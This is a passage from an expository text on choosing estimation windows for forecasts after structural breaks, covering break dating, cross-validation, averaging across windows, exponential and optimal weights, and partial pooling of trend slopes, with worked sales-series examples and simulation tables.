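Here d is the size of the break, and c is 11.0 for 95 percent coverage. If d is two standard deviations, the interval extends about three observations in each direction and covers nearly half of a fifteen-point series. If d is one standard deviation, it extends eleven observations in each direction and covers almost all of the series. In the sales series, where the shift is almost five standard deviations, it extends about half an observation in each direction.

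Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, argue that even these intervals are too narrow for small and moderate breaks. Hansen applied their alternative to the GDP data and got an interval from 1981 to 2011, the end of the sample, while Bai's 90 percent interval ran from 1979 to 1982. Hansen is unsure whether the alternative intervals are too wide.

Uncertainty about the break date carries over to the forecast. In large samples, a forecaster can treat the estimated date as the true one if the break is large. Elliott and Müller (2014) show in *Pre and post break parameter inference* that doing so when the break is smaller makes the estimates on either side look more precise than they are. The interval for a trend fitted to the post-break window will then be too narrow, because it leaves out the possibility that the window starts in the wrong place.

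### Five methods compared

Pesaran and Timmermann's paper on window selection compared five ways to forecast after a possible break. The post-break method uses only the data after the last estimated break. The trade-off method also includes some older observations, with the number set by a bias-variance formula. Cross-validation picks the window that would have forecast best in the recent past. The weighted average combines forecasts from many windows, giving more weight to windows that forecast well recently. The simple average gives all those forecasts equal weight.

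Later sections cover the last three. The post-break method has three steps:

1. Estimate the break dates with Bai and Perron's method, and their number with BIC.
2. Drop every observation up to the last break. If there is no break, keep them all.
3. Fit the model to the remaining data and forecast.

The trade-off method starts from the same estimated date but needs more estimates:

1. Fit the model separately before and after the break, and take the difference as the size of the break.
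2. Estimate the variance of the noise in each part.
3. Put these numbers into the formula for the estimation error, and find the share of old observations that makes it smallest.
4. Refit the model on that longer window and forecast.

Pesaran and Timmermann tested the methods on simulated series of 100 and 200 observations. Each series y depended on its own previous value (coefficient 0.9) and on the previous value of a second series x (coefficient 1). The break came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The method could find up to three breaks, at least ten observations apart. For each case they made 5,000 forecasts one period ahead.

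The table gives the MSFE relative to a forecast that uses all the data, so values below 1 are improvements on that forecast. The series has 100 observations, and any change comes after observation 75. The last three methods do not use an estimated break date here.

| What changed | Post-break, date known | Post-break, date estimated | Trade-off, date estimated | Cross-validation | Weighted average | Simple average |
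|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Coefficient on past y, 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Coefficient on past y, 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Coefficient on past x, 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Coefficient on past x, 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in y, 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

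The post-break window did best among the feasible methods when the break was large. When the coefficient on x rose only to 1.5, the simple average did better, because a small break is hard to date. Dating errors persisted even for large breaks. When the coefficient on x doubled after observation 75, the estimated date averaged observation 62. With 200 observations the dates were more accurate, and for this break the post-break window did almost as well with an estimated date as with the true one.

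When only the noise changed, the post-break window raised the MSFE by about a fifth because it excluded data that were still informative. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that no method is best in every case. They consider it more robust to estimate the break date and then use cross-validation to choose among windows that start no later than the break.

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that modeling the breaks often helped, but no single model was consistently best.

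These simulations all use series much longer than fifteen points. The shortest has 100 observations, and even the latest break leaves 25 after it. If each segment must have at least ten observations, the procedure could not place a break in a series of fifteen, so the post-break method would always use the full series.

### Forecasting soon after a break

Hännikäinen (2016), *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, studies the period just after a break. A post-break window isn't feasible then, because tests can't yet date the break and there are too few observations after it to fit a model. The paper therefore compares methods that don't need a break date.

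The simulated series had 50, 100 or 150 observations before the break, and the forecasts covered the ten periods after it. Each value depended on the one before, and the settings imitated US output and inflation, including later revisions to the data. The expanding window was the most accurate method in about half of the 108 combinations for each of two kinds of data revision. Rolling windows of 20 and 40 observations were never the most accurate.

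In one set of results with 100 earlier observations, the 20-observation window had a root mean squared error 4.1 percent higher than the expanding window's after the constant term rose by half. The short window did better only after a drastic change, when the coefficient on the previous value jumped from 0.25 to 0.75. Its error was then 4.5 percent lower than the expanding window's, but a method that kept all the data and gave old observations less weight did better still.

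The results on US data were more one-sided. In forecasts of inflation after the break of the early 1980s, the alternatives' errors were 7.5 to 52.9 percent larger than those of the expanding window. The expanding window also did well in forecasts of GDP growth from late 2008 to early 2011, but the differences were modest.

This result does not justify keeping all the data in general. The simulated rise in the constant moved the long-run mean from 2 to 3, which is less than the main shocks' standard deviation of 1.5. For a shift of that size, the algebra of the previous section also favors using some old data. A trending series whose slope has doubled differs because the error from the old slope grows with the forecast lead, and Hännikäinen's forecasts look only one period ahead.

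### When the cause of the break is known

Break dating works best when the break is large and the forecaster knows its cause from outside the data, such as a statistical agency changing a definition or a central bank adopting an inflation target. The forecaster then doesn't have to search for the date, so the lower critical value applies and trimming is unnecessary. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, knowing the date of the larger change in the coefficient on past y cut the MSFE by 59 percent relative to the full sample, compared with 52 percent when the date was estimated.

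After reviewing the more complicated methods, Hansen also recommends the simple rule of testing for a break, estimating its date, computing intervals for the date by both methods, and fitting the model to the data after the break. Hansen adds that economic judgment should supplement the statistics.

Outside knowledge helps only if it is independent of the data. A forecaster who sees a bend in a chart and then looks for an event near that date has already searched the data, so the lower critical value no longer applies. It is safer to write down the event and the expected direction of the change before looking at the series. Even then, an important event may not have changed the slope.

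Even when the break date is known, a slope fitted to only three points after the break is very imprecise. Including a few points from before the break may improve the forecast, as in the trend example of the previous section.

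## Letting past forecast errors choose the window

A post-break window is little help when tests can't find the break or when the process drifts without one. The forecaster can instead try several windows on recent data and keep the one that would have forecast best. This is cross-validation, and it requires neither a break date nor a model of how the process changes.

### Cross-validation step by step

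The procedure has four steps:

1. Reserve the latest observations as test points.
2. For each candidate window, forecast the first test point using only earlier data, then move forward and forecast the next, up to the last.
3. Average the squared errors of each window to get its MSFE.
4. Keep the window with the lowest MSFE and use it on the latest data to make the real forecast.

This works like a backtest, except that the forecaster uses the scores to choose the window. Epoch AI, a research organization, has used this method on AI trends, as a later section describes.

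On the sales series, suppose the forecaster reserves years 9 to 12 and tries rolling windows of two, four and eight years. The squared errors are:

| Year under forecast | Growth | Two-year window | Four-year window | Eight-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 72.3 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 22 | 72.3 | 105.1 | 126.6 |
| 11 | 19 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 42.3 |
| 12 | 22 | 2.3 | 25.0 | 74.4 |
| MSFE | | 36.8 | 51.0 | 73.1 |
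| MSFE if year 12 had been 9 | | 69.3 | 60.8 | 59.2 |

The two-year window ranks first and gives a forecast of 20.5 percent for year 13. But if growth in year 12 had been 9 percent, with the other three test points unchanged, the two-year window would have ranked last and the eight-year window first.

The window with the smallest past errors may also be the wrong one for the next forecast. The two-year window did well in years 11 and 12 because it had already dropped the slow years, while the four-year window still included some of them. By the end of year 12, the four-year window also contains only post-break data. If the mean has been constant since year 9, the four-year average now has half the variance of the two-year average.

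Pesaran and Timmermann proposed, and Hirano and Wright analyze, a version in which the candidates are start dates instead of lengths. Each window starts at a fixed date and expands through the test period. On the sales series, start dates in years 1, 5 and 7 give MSFEs of 78.7, 64.8 and 65.0, so the method chooses year 5, narrowly ahead of year 7. Because every window needs some data before the first test point, this version can't start a window after a break that falls inside the test period. Here, that rules out year 9, the first year after the break.

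### Why the scores are noisy

Write a test outcome as μ + ε and a window's forecast as μ + a, where a is the window's estimation error. The squared forecast error is then

(ε − a)² = ε² − 2aε + a²

The forecaster wants to compare a² across windows. If they test every window on the same points, the first term, ε², is the same for each window and cancels. Hirano and Wright warn that if the test points differ, ε² dominates the comparison in large samples.

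The middle term doesn't cancel. It averages to zero over many test points, but it can determine the ranking when there are only a few, especially if the windows give very different forecasts. For year 12, the two-year and eight-year forecasts are 7.1 points apart, so lowering the outcome by 13 points changes the difference between their squared errors by 2 × 7.1 × 13, or about 185.

Small differences between windows take many test points to detect. In a stable series with noise of standard deviation s, the average of the last eight observations has an expected squared error 0.125s² lower than the average of the last four. But each comparison of squared errors also includes a term that multiplies the test point's noise by the gap between the two forecasts, and this term has a standard deviation of about 0.71s². It takes 32 test points for the expected advantage to equal one standard deviation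 of the noise in the average comparison.

Reserving more test points reduces this noise, but the scores then reflect older conditions, and less data remains for the first forecasts. Hirano and Wright reserve the last 10 percent of the sample in their simulations, and Djogbenou reserves 25 percent. In a series of fifteen points, 10 percent is one or two test points and 25 percent is about four.

### Instability too small to detect reliably

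Large-sample theory usually keeps the size of a break fixed while the sample grows. Any reasonable test eventually detects such a break, so the theory is of little use to a forecaster who can't tell whether a break occurred. Hirano and Wright instead let the instability shrink as the sample size T grows, in proportion to 1/√T for a single break. The evidence for a break therefore never becomes conclusive, however long the series.

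In their main example, the mean shifts by 10/√T noise standard deviations, which is one standard deviation with 100 observations and about 2.6 with 15. They also study random-walk drift at three speeds. For each case, they derive the distribution of the start date that a method picks, and then the error of the resulting forecast.

With a single break, the least-squares estimate of its date stays close to the true date, while the start dates chosen by cross-validation are more spread out. Under drift there is no true break date, and the least-squares estimates have no clear center. The cross-validation start dates are also widely scattered, with some concentration at the two extremes, the full sample and the shortest window allowed.

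Hirano and Wright propose a variant, Laplace cross-validation, that doesn't depend on a single winner. It gives each start date a weight of

exp(−C/(2s²))

where C is the sum of squared errors over the test points and s² the noise variance. The window then starts at the weighted average of the dates. In the sales example, with s² = 4, years 5 and 7 get almost equal weight and year 1 gets almost none, so the window starts in year 6.

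The table gives each method's estimation error, scaled so that using all the data of a stable series gives 1. The first column of numbers, derived from their formulas, is for a forecaster who knows the size and type of instability and picks the best fixed start date.

| Instability | Best fixed start | Estimated break date | Trade-off method | Cross-validation | Laplace cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
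| Break a quarter of the way through | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Break halfway | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Break three quarters of the way through | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| Slow drift | 1.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Drift five times as fast | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Drift ten times as fast | 11.5 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 15.4 |

If there was one break, dating it works much better than cross-validation. Under drift, cross-validation does better than dating a break that doesn't exist. The Laplace version is usually better still, but it does badly after a late break because averaging pulls the start date toward the middle of the sample, which brings in a lot of pre-break data.

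Cross-validation also increases forecast error when nothing has changed. In simulations of 100 stable observations, its estimation error on the same scale was 4.37, against 1.74 for the Laplace version. Cross-validation raises the MSFE by only about 3 percent in this case, because most of the MSFE is noise in the future observation. With fifteen observations, the same scaled error would raise the MSFE by about 21 percent.

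Pesaran and Timmermann's preferred version, which considers only start dates at or before an estimated break, reduces this loss of accuracy. In the same simulations, it lowered the error from 4.37 to 3.40 with no break and from 6.54 to 5.25 with a break halfway. But under the fastest drift, it raised the error from 11.8 to 13.8 because it ruled out the short windows needed there.

The gains on real data were small. Across the 210 American macroeconomic series described earlier, cross-validation raised the root mean squared error by 1.7 percent on average relative to the full sample, and the Laplace version lowered it by 0.5 percent. Cross-validation never selected the full sample throughout a series, while dating breaks with BIC did so in 68 percent of them. On average, the forecasts from BIC were about as good as those from the full sample.

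The Laplace version helped more in forecasts of US inflation from unemployment, especially further ahead. For the overall price index of consumer spending, the Laplace version had a root mean squared error about 1 percent lower than ordinary cross-validation one quarter ahead, and 8 percent lower four quarters ahead.

### Comparing windows with an estimate of current conditions

Cross-validation rewards windows that worked over the test period, when the parameters may have been different. Inoue and colleagues try to measure a window's error at the end of the sample instead. Given the data up to today, the expected squared error of a window of length R is

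σ² + (ŷ_R − m)²

Here ŷ_R is the forecast from that window, and m is the forecast that the true current parameters would give. Since m is unknown, the method estimates it with a local linear regression, which uses a longer stretch of data (the pilot window) and lets each parameter change linearly over time. The method then picks the R whose forecast is closest to the estimate of m.

On the sales series, with all twelve years as the pilot window, a line through the growth rates reaches 20.7 percent in year 13. The two-, four- and eight-year averages are 20.5, 20.0 and 15.0 percent, so the method picks two years, whose average is closest. If growth in year 12 had been 9 percent, the line would have reached 16.4 percent and the method would have picked four years, whose average would have been 16.75 percent. Cross-validation would have switched from two years to eight.

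Inoue and colleagues tested using the pilot forecasts themselves, made directly from local linear regressions. These did well one period ahead but tended to do poorly two periods ahead, and they were quite sensitive to how the parameters changed.

In theory, the error from estimating m becomes negligible in large samples. This requires both the pilot window and the candidate windows to grow with the sample, but more slowly than it does. The candidates must also become very short relative to the pilot window. The parameters must change smoothly, and the data can't contain a unit root, which rules out series that behave like a random walk.

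In practice, the method has two stages:

1. Test for constant parameters with Bai and Perron's procedure. If the test doesn't reject, use the full sample.
2. Otherwise, choose the pilot window by cross-validation, then search for the best R between 1.5 and 4 times T^(2/3), with a minimum of 20 observations.

With 100 observations, the search covers windows of about 32 to 86 observations. The theory requires the pilot window to be much longer than the longest of these, which is impossible in a sample of 100. With 15 observations, the minimum window is longer than the series, so there are no windows to search.

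Inoue and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of 22 processes, with 100 and 200 observations. The method did very well when parameters changed smoothly. After a single break, it nearly matched or beat the best existing methods, even when the break was 95 percent of the way through the sample. When the parameters were constant, it lost a little accuracy because the first-stage test wrongly rejects 5 percent of the time.

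Hirano and Wright tested the same method and got more mixed results. With 100 observations, it had a lower estimation error than cross-validation when nothing changed (3.10 against 4.37), after a break halfway (4.24 against 6.54) and under moderate drift (6.00 against 6.78). Its error was higher after a break at observation 75 (9.06 against 7.56) and under fast drift (14.3 against 11.8). The minimum window length of 32 observations probably explains this, since only 25 observations follow the late break and the best window under fast drift is about 17 observations long.

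Inoue and colleagues tested their method on quarterly US data, comparing its forecasts for 1984 to 2014 with those from a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, the method often reduced the root mean squared error, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. For inflation, it rarely beat the fixed window at short horizons, though it improved some long-range forecasts based on measures such as employment. Tests suggested that the parameters were unstable in the output models but stable in the inflation models, so adjusting the window had less potential to improve the inflation forecasts.

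The method also did worse during the recession of 2007 to 2009. Inoue and colleagues suggest that an outlier may be responsible, since the method assumes smooth change. They also note that it uses one window for all the parameters, even if some change faster than others, so its performance should deteriorate in models with many predictors. Because forecasters rarely know whether they face breaks or smooth change, Inoue and colleagues advise comparing methods designed for each.

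### When the predictors are estimates

When the predictors are factors condensed from many economic series, the forecaster has to estimate the factors as well as their effect on the outcome, and both may change over time. Djogbenou extends the method of Inoue and colleagues to this case. With N series and T dates, the part of the squared error that the forecaster can influence is of order

1/R + 1/N + R²/T²

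The first and last terms reflect the usual trade-off between noise and staleness. The middle term comes from estimating the factors and doesn't depend on the window's length, so with few series even the best window leaves a sizable error.

The new procedure re-estimates the factors for every candidate window. It also uses local linear regressions to estimate how strongly each series currently responds to the factors. Djogbenou proves that the chosen window's loss approaches the lowest loss among the candidates. The proof requires the window to be short relative to both the pilot window and the number of series.

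In simulations with 100 series and 100 dates, the root mean squared errors relative to the full sample were:

| What changed | Factors treated as known | New procedure | Window chosen with the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Break halfway | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Smooth change | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The new procedure comes close to a choice made with the true parameters, which no real forecaster would know. But the simulated changes were very large. At the break, the factor's effect on the outcome tripled and the constant rose from 1 to 5, so the full sample was a weak benchmark. Djogbenou doesn't test the procedure on real data.

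### Lengthening the window while the estimates agree

If a short window and a longer one give nearly the same estimate, there is little sign that the older data are stale, and the longer window is safer because its estimate is less noisy. Li and colleagues turn this idea into a method for forecasting financial risk. For each candidate window, they measure how much worse its estimate fits the recent data in each shorter window than the shorter window's own estimate does. A candidate passes if the difference never exceeds a threshold.

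The forecaster can begin with short windows and work up, but shouldn't stop at the first failure, because the method keeps the longest window that passes all its comparisons, even if a shorter one failed.

The threshold comes from the bootstrap, which estimates noise by resampling the data:

1. From the shorter window, draw as many observations as it holds, with replacement.
2. Re-estimate the parameter on this resample, and measure how much worse the new estimate fits the original window than the window's own estimate does.
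3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 90th percentile as the threshold.

For a mean, the loss in fit equals the squared difference between the two windows' averages. With i observations in the shorter window, the threshold is about 2.7s²/i, so a longer window fails if its average is more than about 1.64 standard errors from the shorter window's average.

On the sales series, with windows of at least two years, this method picks four years. Five years is too long because the five-year average growth rate of 18 is 2.5 points below the two-year average of 20.5, and the threshold allows a gap of only 1.5. The example also shows that the method is weak on tiny windows, because resampling the last two growth rates can only produce averages of 19, 20.5 or 22.

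Li and colleagues illustrate the method with 500 observations whose mean shifts after the first 250. The candidate windows are the last 250 observations and all 500. The longer window's average lies halfway between the two means, so its squared difference from the shorter window's average is about a quarter of the squared shift. If that difference exceeds the threshold, the method selects the shorter window.

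With a threshold of 2.7s²/250, the comparison rejects the longer window about half the time when the shift is 0.21 standard deviations. With only seven observations on each side, the shift would have to be about 1.24 standard deviations for the same rejection rate. Both shifts are 2.3 times the size at which pooling the data starts to hurt the forecast, so a single comparison errs toward the longer window. Comparing a candidate with many shorter windows has the opposite effect, because each comparison has about a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good window. The combined chance grows with each comparison, though Li and colleagues can't calculate it exactly.

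The main tests forecast value at risk, defined here as the loss that should be exceeded on only one day in twenty. In simulations of 2,000 observations where the mean shifted by two standard deviations halfway through, the method's mean squared error was 0.019, against 0.028 for a rolling window of 250 observations and 0.125 for the full sample. When the mean followed a gentler random path, the 250-observation window did slightly better, with an error of 0.0155 against the method's 0.0177.

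Li and colleagues also forecast daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They scored the forecasts on value at risk together with the average loss on days that exceed it. The method's average score was about 4 percent better than that of the best fixed window, 250 days. Results for periods of stress were less clear. An earlier version of the method, which set its threshold with a formula instead of the bootstrap, did better in the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 crash. Around the American tariffs of 2025, a 750-day window did slightly better than either version.

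### Trying many windows and reporting the best

The lowest MSFE in a cross-validation tends to understate future error, because a window can achieve it partly by luck. The same problem, known as data snooping, arises when researchers try many windows to show that a model can forecast at all and report only the best result.

Rossi and Inoue simulated samples of 200 observations in which the model under test had no real advantage, and applied standard tests that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the best result got a false positive 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the test. Trying only five windows still gave a rate above 13 percent. The problem remained in simulations with 2,000 observations.

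Using one arbitrary window avoids the snooping, but if a predictor has worked only since a recent break, a long window may dilute its effect so much that the test doesn't detect it.

Rossi and Inoue address this by computing the test statistic for every window length between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, then using either the largest value or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. For a two-sided comparison of two models, neither of which contains the other, the 5 percent critical value is 1.96 for a single window, 2.75 for the largest statistic, and 1.74 for the average, which is lower because averaging smooths out lucky results. Forecasters can use these tests to check whether a finding holds up across window lengths, but not to choose a window.

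They applied the tests to exchange rates, where it has long been hard for economic models to beat a forecast of no change. One model used the difference between two countries' interest rates. The other used differences in inflation and in output relative to its trend, which central banks respond to when setting interest rates. The data were monthly, from 1973 to early 2008.

With a single window of 120 months, the interest-rate model beat the no-change forecast at the 5 percent level for Canada and Italy, and the other model did so for Canada and the United Kingdom. The tests that search across windows gave much more evidence of predictive ability, despite their stricter critical values. This evidence came mainly from short windows, which Rossi and Inoue take as a sign that the relationships were unstable. They also caution that testing many combinations of country and model is another form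 of snooping, which their tests don't correct for.

A forecaster who chooses the window by cross-validation can get a fairer estimate of future error by backtesting the whole procedure. At each past date, the forecaster chooses a window using only the data available then, forecasts the next observation, and records the error. On the sales series, cross-validation uses four test points and needs at least two years of data before the first, so the backtest starts at the end of year 6. That leaves six forecasts to score, and the first three were made before growth had visibly changed.

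## Averaging over windows and weighting recent data more

On a short series, a single odd observation can change which window cross-validation picks. A forecaster can instead average the forecasts from all the windows. Pesaran and Timmermann included this simple average in their comparison of methods, and *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) explains why it helps.

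### Averaging forecasts from several windows

The procedure needs neither a break date nor a test:

1. Choose a shortest and a longest window. The longest is usually the whole series.
2. Choose some lengths in between, with every window ending at the latest observation.
3. Fit the same model to each window and make a forecast.
4. Take the mean of the forecasts.

On the sales series, windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 years give forecasts of 21.0, 16.2, 14.3 and 13.3 percent, and their mean is 16.2 percent. The latest three years are in all four windows, while the first three are in only one. A year has a weight of 1/3 in the three-year window, 1/6 in the six-year window and so on, and its final weight is a quarter of the sum:

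| Years | Windows that include them | Weight of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 3, 6, 9 and 12 years | 17.4% |
| 7–9 | 6, 9 and 12 years | 9.0% |
| 4–6 | 9 and 12 years | 4.9% |
| 1–3 | 12 years | 2.1% |

Averaging over windows is therefore a way of weighting recent data more. After a break in the mean, each window's bias is proportional to its share of pre-break data. The longest window has the largest share, so the average is always less biased than a forecast from that window alone, as Pesaran and Pick prove. The price is usually a higher variance. Here is the MSFE for the sales example, with noise of standard deviation 2 and a break four years ago:

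| Size of break | All twelve years | Last four years | Average of four windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 5.00 | 4.49 |
| 1 point | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| 2 points | 6.11 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 4 points | 11.44 | 5.00 | 6.91 |
| 10 points | 48.78 | 5.00 | 19.62 |

After a one-point break, the average beats the best single window, which has an MSFE of 4.75. The average also beats the post-break window for breaks of up to about 0.9 standard deviations. After a ten-point break, the average's MSFE is well under half that of the full series but four times that of the post-break window.

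Averaging forecasts from different windows limits the damage from a bad window because the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The average forecast therefore can't do worse than the worst window, but a forecaster who knows the best window will often do better by using it alone.

For trends, the shortest window needs more care. Take the earlier series of sixteen points whose slope doubles halfway, and forecast eight periods ahead. The estimation errors are:

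| Noise | Last 8 points | All 16 points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 3.3 | 33.8 | 9.7 |
| s = 2 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 13.8 |
| s = 5 | 81.8 | 52.3 | 43.1 |

When the data are very noisy, the average is more accurate than either window alone. But adding a third window of only four points would raise the variance of the average from 1.4s² to 3.6s², because a slope fitted to four points is so imprecise.

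### Exponential weights

Exponential down-weighting multiplies an observation's weight by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for each period of age. With T observations, the forecast of a mean is

ŷ = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ)] · (y_T + γ·y_{T−1} + γ²·y_{T−2} + … + γᵀ⁻¹·y₁)

The fraction in front makes the weights add up to one. To compare γ with a window length, we can ask how many equally weighted observations would give an average with the same variance. This effective number of observations is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. On a long series, it is close to

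(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

On a short series it can't exceed the number of points:

| γ | Effective number, long series | Effective number, 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 14.3 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 15.0 |

On a long series, exponential weights and a rolling window of the same effective length have the same average age of data, so they lag equally far behind a steady rise. They respond differently to a break. Four periods after the break, exponential weights with γ = 0.8 still put 41 percent of the weight on old data, while a nine-period rolling window puts 56 percent there. After nine periods, the rolling window has dropped all the old data, but the exponential weights still put 13 percent on it.

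Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as choosing a window, because a low γ makes the forecast noisy and a high γ gives too much weight to outdated data. On the sales series, the forecast is 20.2 percent with γ = 0.5, 16.5 percent with 0.8 and 14.1 percent with 0.95, which is almost the same range as the forecasts from different windows. Pesaran and Pick calculated that, with 100 observations and a recent break of one standard deviation, γ = 0.95 lowered the MSFE by 0.13 to 0.23 times the noise variance compared with averaging over windows, while γ = 0.99 raised it by about as much.

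Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, choose the decay rate from the data by minimizing the mean squared forecast error. They prove results for this choice under ongoing change of unknown form, and report that it performed well on 97 American macroeconomic series. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible rolling window that can give each observation a different weight, and constrain the weights using cross-validation.

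With few test points, a decay rate chosen from the data is as uncertain as a window chosen the same way. If the forecaster scores the three values of γ on years 9 to 12 of the sales series, the MSFEs are 36.3 for γ = 0.5, 59.1 for 0.8 and 74.1 for 0.95. If growth in year 12 had been 9 percent instead of 22, the MSFEs would have been 54.7, 55.8 and 58.4, too close to guide the choice.

### The weights that minimize forecast error

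Exponential weighting and averaging over windows both fix the shape of the weights in advance. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) instead derive the weights that minimize the MSFE one period ahead. These weights depend on the kind of instability.

If the mean follows a random walk, the best weights are close to exponential on a long series, provided γ isn't too near one. The right γ depends on δ, the standard deviation of the steps divided by that of the noise:

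δ = (1 − γ)/√γ

In the earlier example with noise of 2 and steps of 0.5, δ is 0.25 and γ is 0.78, which corresponds to about eight effective observations. The ideal weights give an MSFE of 5.13, only 3 percent lower than the 5.29 from the best rolling window.

A forecaster who has to estimate γ may lose that gain. In simulations with 50 observations where the right γ was 0.9, Pesaran and colleagues found that exponential weights with an estimated γ lowered the MSFE by 3.0 percent relative to equal weights, while averaging over windows lowered it by 7.6 percent. When the drift was faster and the right γ was 0.8, exponential weights with an estimated γ lowered the MSFE by 29.8 percent, more than the 24.4 percent from averaging.

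After a single break, the best weights form a step function. Every observation from before the break gets one weight and every observation after it gets a larger one. With m old observations, n new ones and a break of size d, the weights are

old weight = 1/(m + n + mn·d²/s²)

new weight = (1 + m·d²/s²) × old weight

In the sales example with a one-point break, each of the eight old years gets 5 percent of the weight and each of the four new years gets 15 percent. The MSFE is 4.60, slightly below the four-window average's 4.64. With the actual ten-point break, the old years together get only 1 percent of the weight.

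The best weight on pre-break data is above zero, however large the break. If these data have a total weight of p and the break has size d, they add a squared bias of p²d². For small p, they reduce the variance roughly in proportion to p, so a small enough weight always lowers the error. A window can't scale down an observation's weight in this way because it either drops the observation or counts it in full.

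Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already made this argument against all-or-nothing windows. They estimate the break dates, give the latest stable period a weight of one, and choose a separate weight for each earlier period to minimize the forecast error. Suppose a window contains four new observations and two of the eight old ones. Using all eight old observations, each with a quarter of the weight of a new one, would keep the old data's total influence and the resulting bias the same, but reduce the variance from 0.167s² to 0.125s².

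With several breaks, the best weights can be higher for old observations than for recent ones. In one example from Pesaran and colleagues, the first 30 of 100 observations have a mean 0.5 standard deviations below the current mean, and the next 30 have a mean 1.5 standard deviations above it. Each of the first 30 observations gets a weight of 1.4 percent, more than the 1.1 percent for each of the latest 40, because the low early values offset the high middle ones. This works only if the forecaster knows the sizes of both breaks fairly accurately.

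Usually the forecaster knows neither the date nor the size. Pesaran and colleagues therefore average the optimal weights over all possible break dates, treating each date as equally likely. On a long series, the size of the break hardly matters for the result, and an observation at position t out of T gets a weight of about

−ln(1 − t/T)/T

Averaging over every possible window gives almost the same weights. For a large break at a known date, the best weights are close to those of the post-break window, and each possible date has its own post-break window. A forecaster who averages over all windows therefore acts roughly as if one sizable break had happened at an unknown date.

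### Partial pooling of slopes

The same reasoning applies to a trend whose slope may have changed. Partial pooling fits one slope to the recent points and another to the older ones, then moves the recent slope part of the way toward the older, long-run slope:

pooled slope = (1 − p) × recent slope + p × long-run slope

p = V_recent/(V_recent + V_long + D²)

V_recent and V_long are the squared standard errors of the two slopes, and D is the typical size of a lasting change in slope. The less precise the recent slope is, the further the formula moves it toward the long-window slope. For a mean, the same formula gives the total weight that the optimal step function puts on the old data.

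Suppose a forecaster has fifteen quarterly measurements of a quantity that grows exponentially, with noise of half a doubling. The first ten show growth of one doubling a year, with a standard error of 0.22, and the last five show two doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.63. If slopes typically change by about half a doubling a year, then

p = 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.57

The pooled slope is 1.43 doublings a year, a doubling time of 8.4 months, compared with 12 months from the old data and 6 from the recent data. The forecast line still passes through the center of the recent points, so old data affect the slope but not the recent average level. If the faster pace continued for five more quarters, the standard error of the recent slope would fall to 0.22 and p to 0.14. The pooled slope would then be 1.86, a doubling time of about 6.5 months.

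If the assumed D is right, the pooled slope has an expected squared error of 0.17, against 0.40 for the recent slope alone and 0.30 for the long-run slope alone. But D is hard to estimate from one series with a single possible break. The forecaster could estimate it from the gap between the two slopes, here one doubling a year. Subtracting the part of the squared gap that noise would explain leaves D² = 0.55, which changes the pooled estimate of the doubling time to 7.5 months. If the slope had really changed by two doublings a year, using D = 0.5 would raise the pooled slope's expected squared error to 1.40, far above the 0.40 for the recent slope alone.

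### Averaging compared with dating the break

Pesaran and Pick tested window averaging on weekly returns from futures on 20 stock indexes, with data up to November 2008. They averaged forecasts from ten windows, ranging from 15 to 156 weeks. The averaged forecasts had a root mean squared error 3.2 percent lower than forecasts from a post-break window with an estimated break date, and the difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 indexes.

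Most of that gain came from not relying on an estimated break date. A plain rolling window of 85 weeks, the average length of the ten windows, did almost exactly as well, and averaging did not significantly beat it for any index. Even the expanding window's error was 3.0 percent lower than the post-break window's. Weekly returns are so noisy that breaks in their mean are hard to detect, which favors methods that don't estimate break dates.

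Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared a monitoring method with robust methods, which weight recent data more whether or not there is any sign of a break. The monitoring method repeats a CUSUM test as each observation arrives, with critical values that allow for the repetition. It forecasts from the full sample until the test detects a break. It then waits a few periods before gradually shifting weight to a model fitted only to data since the detection.

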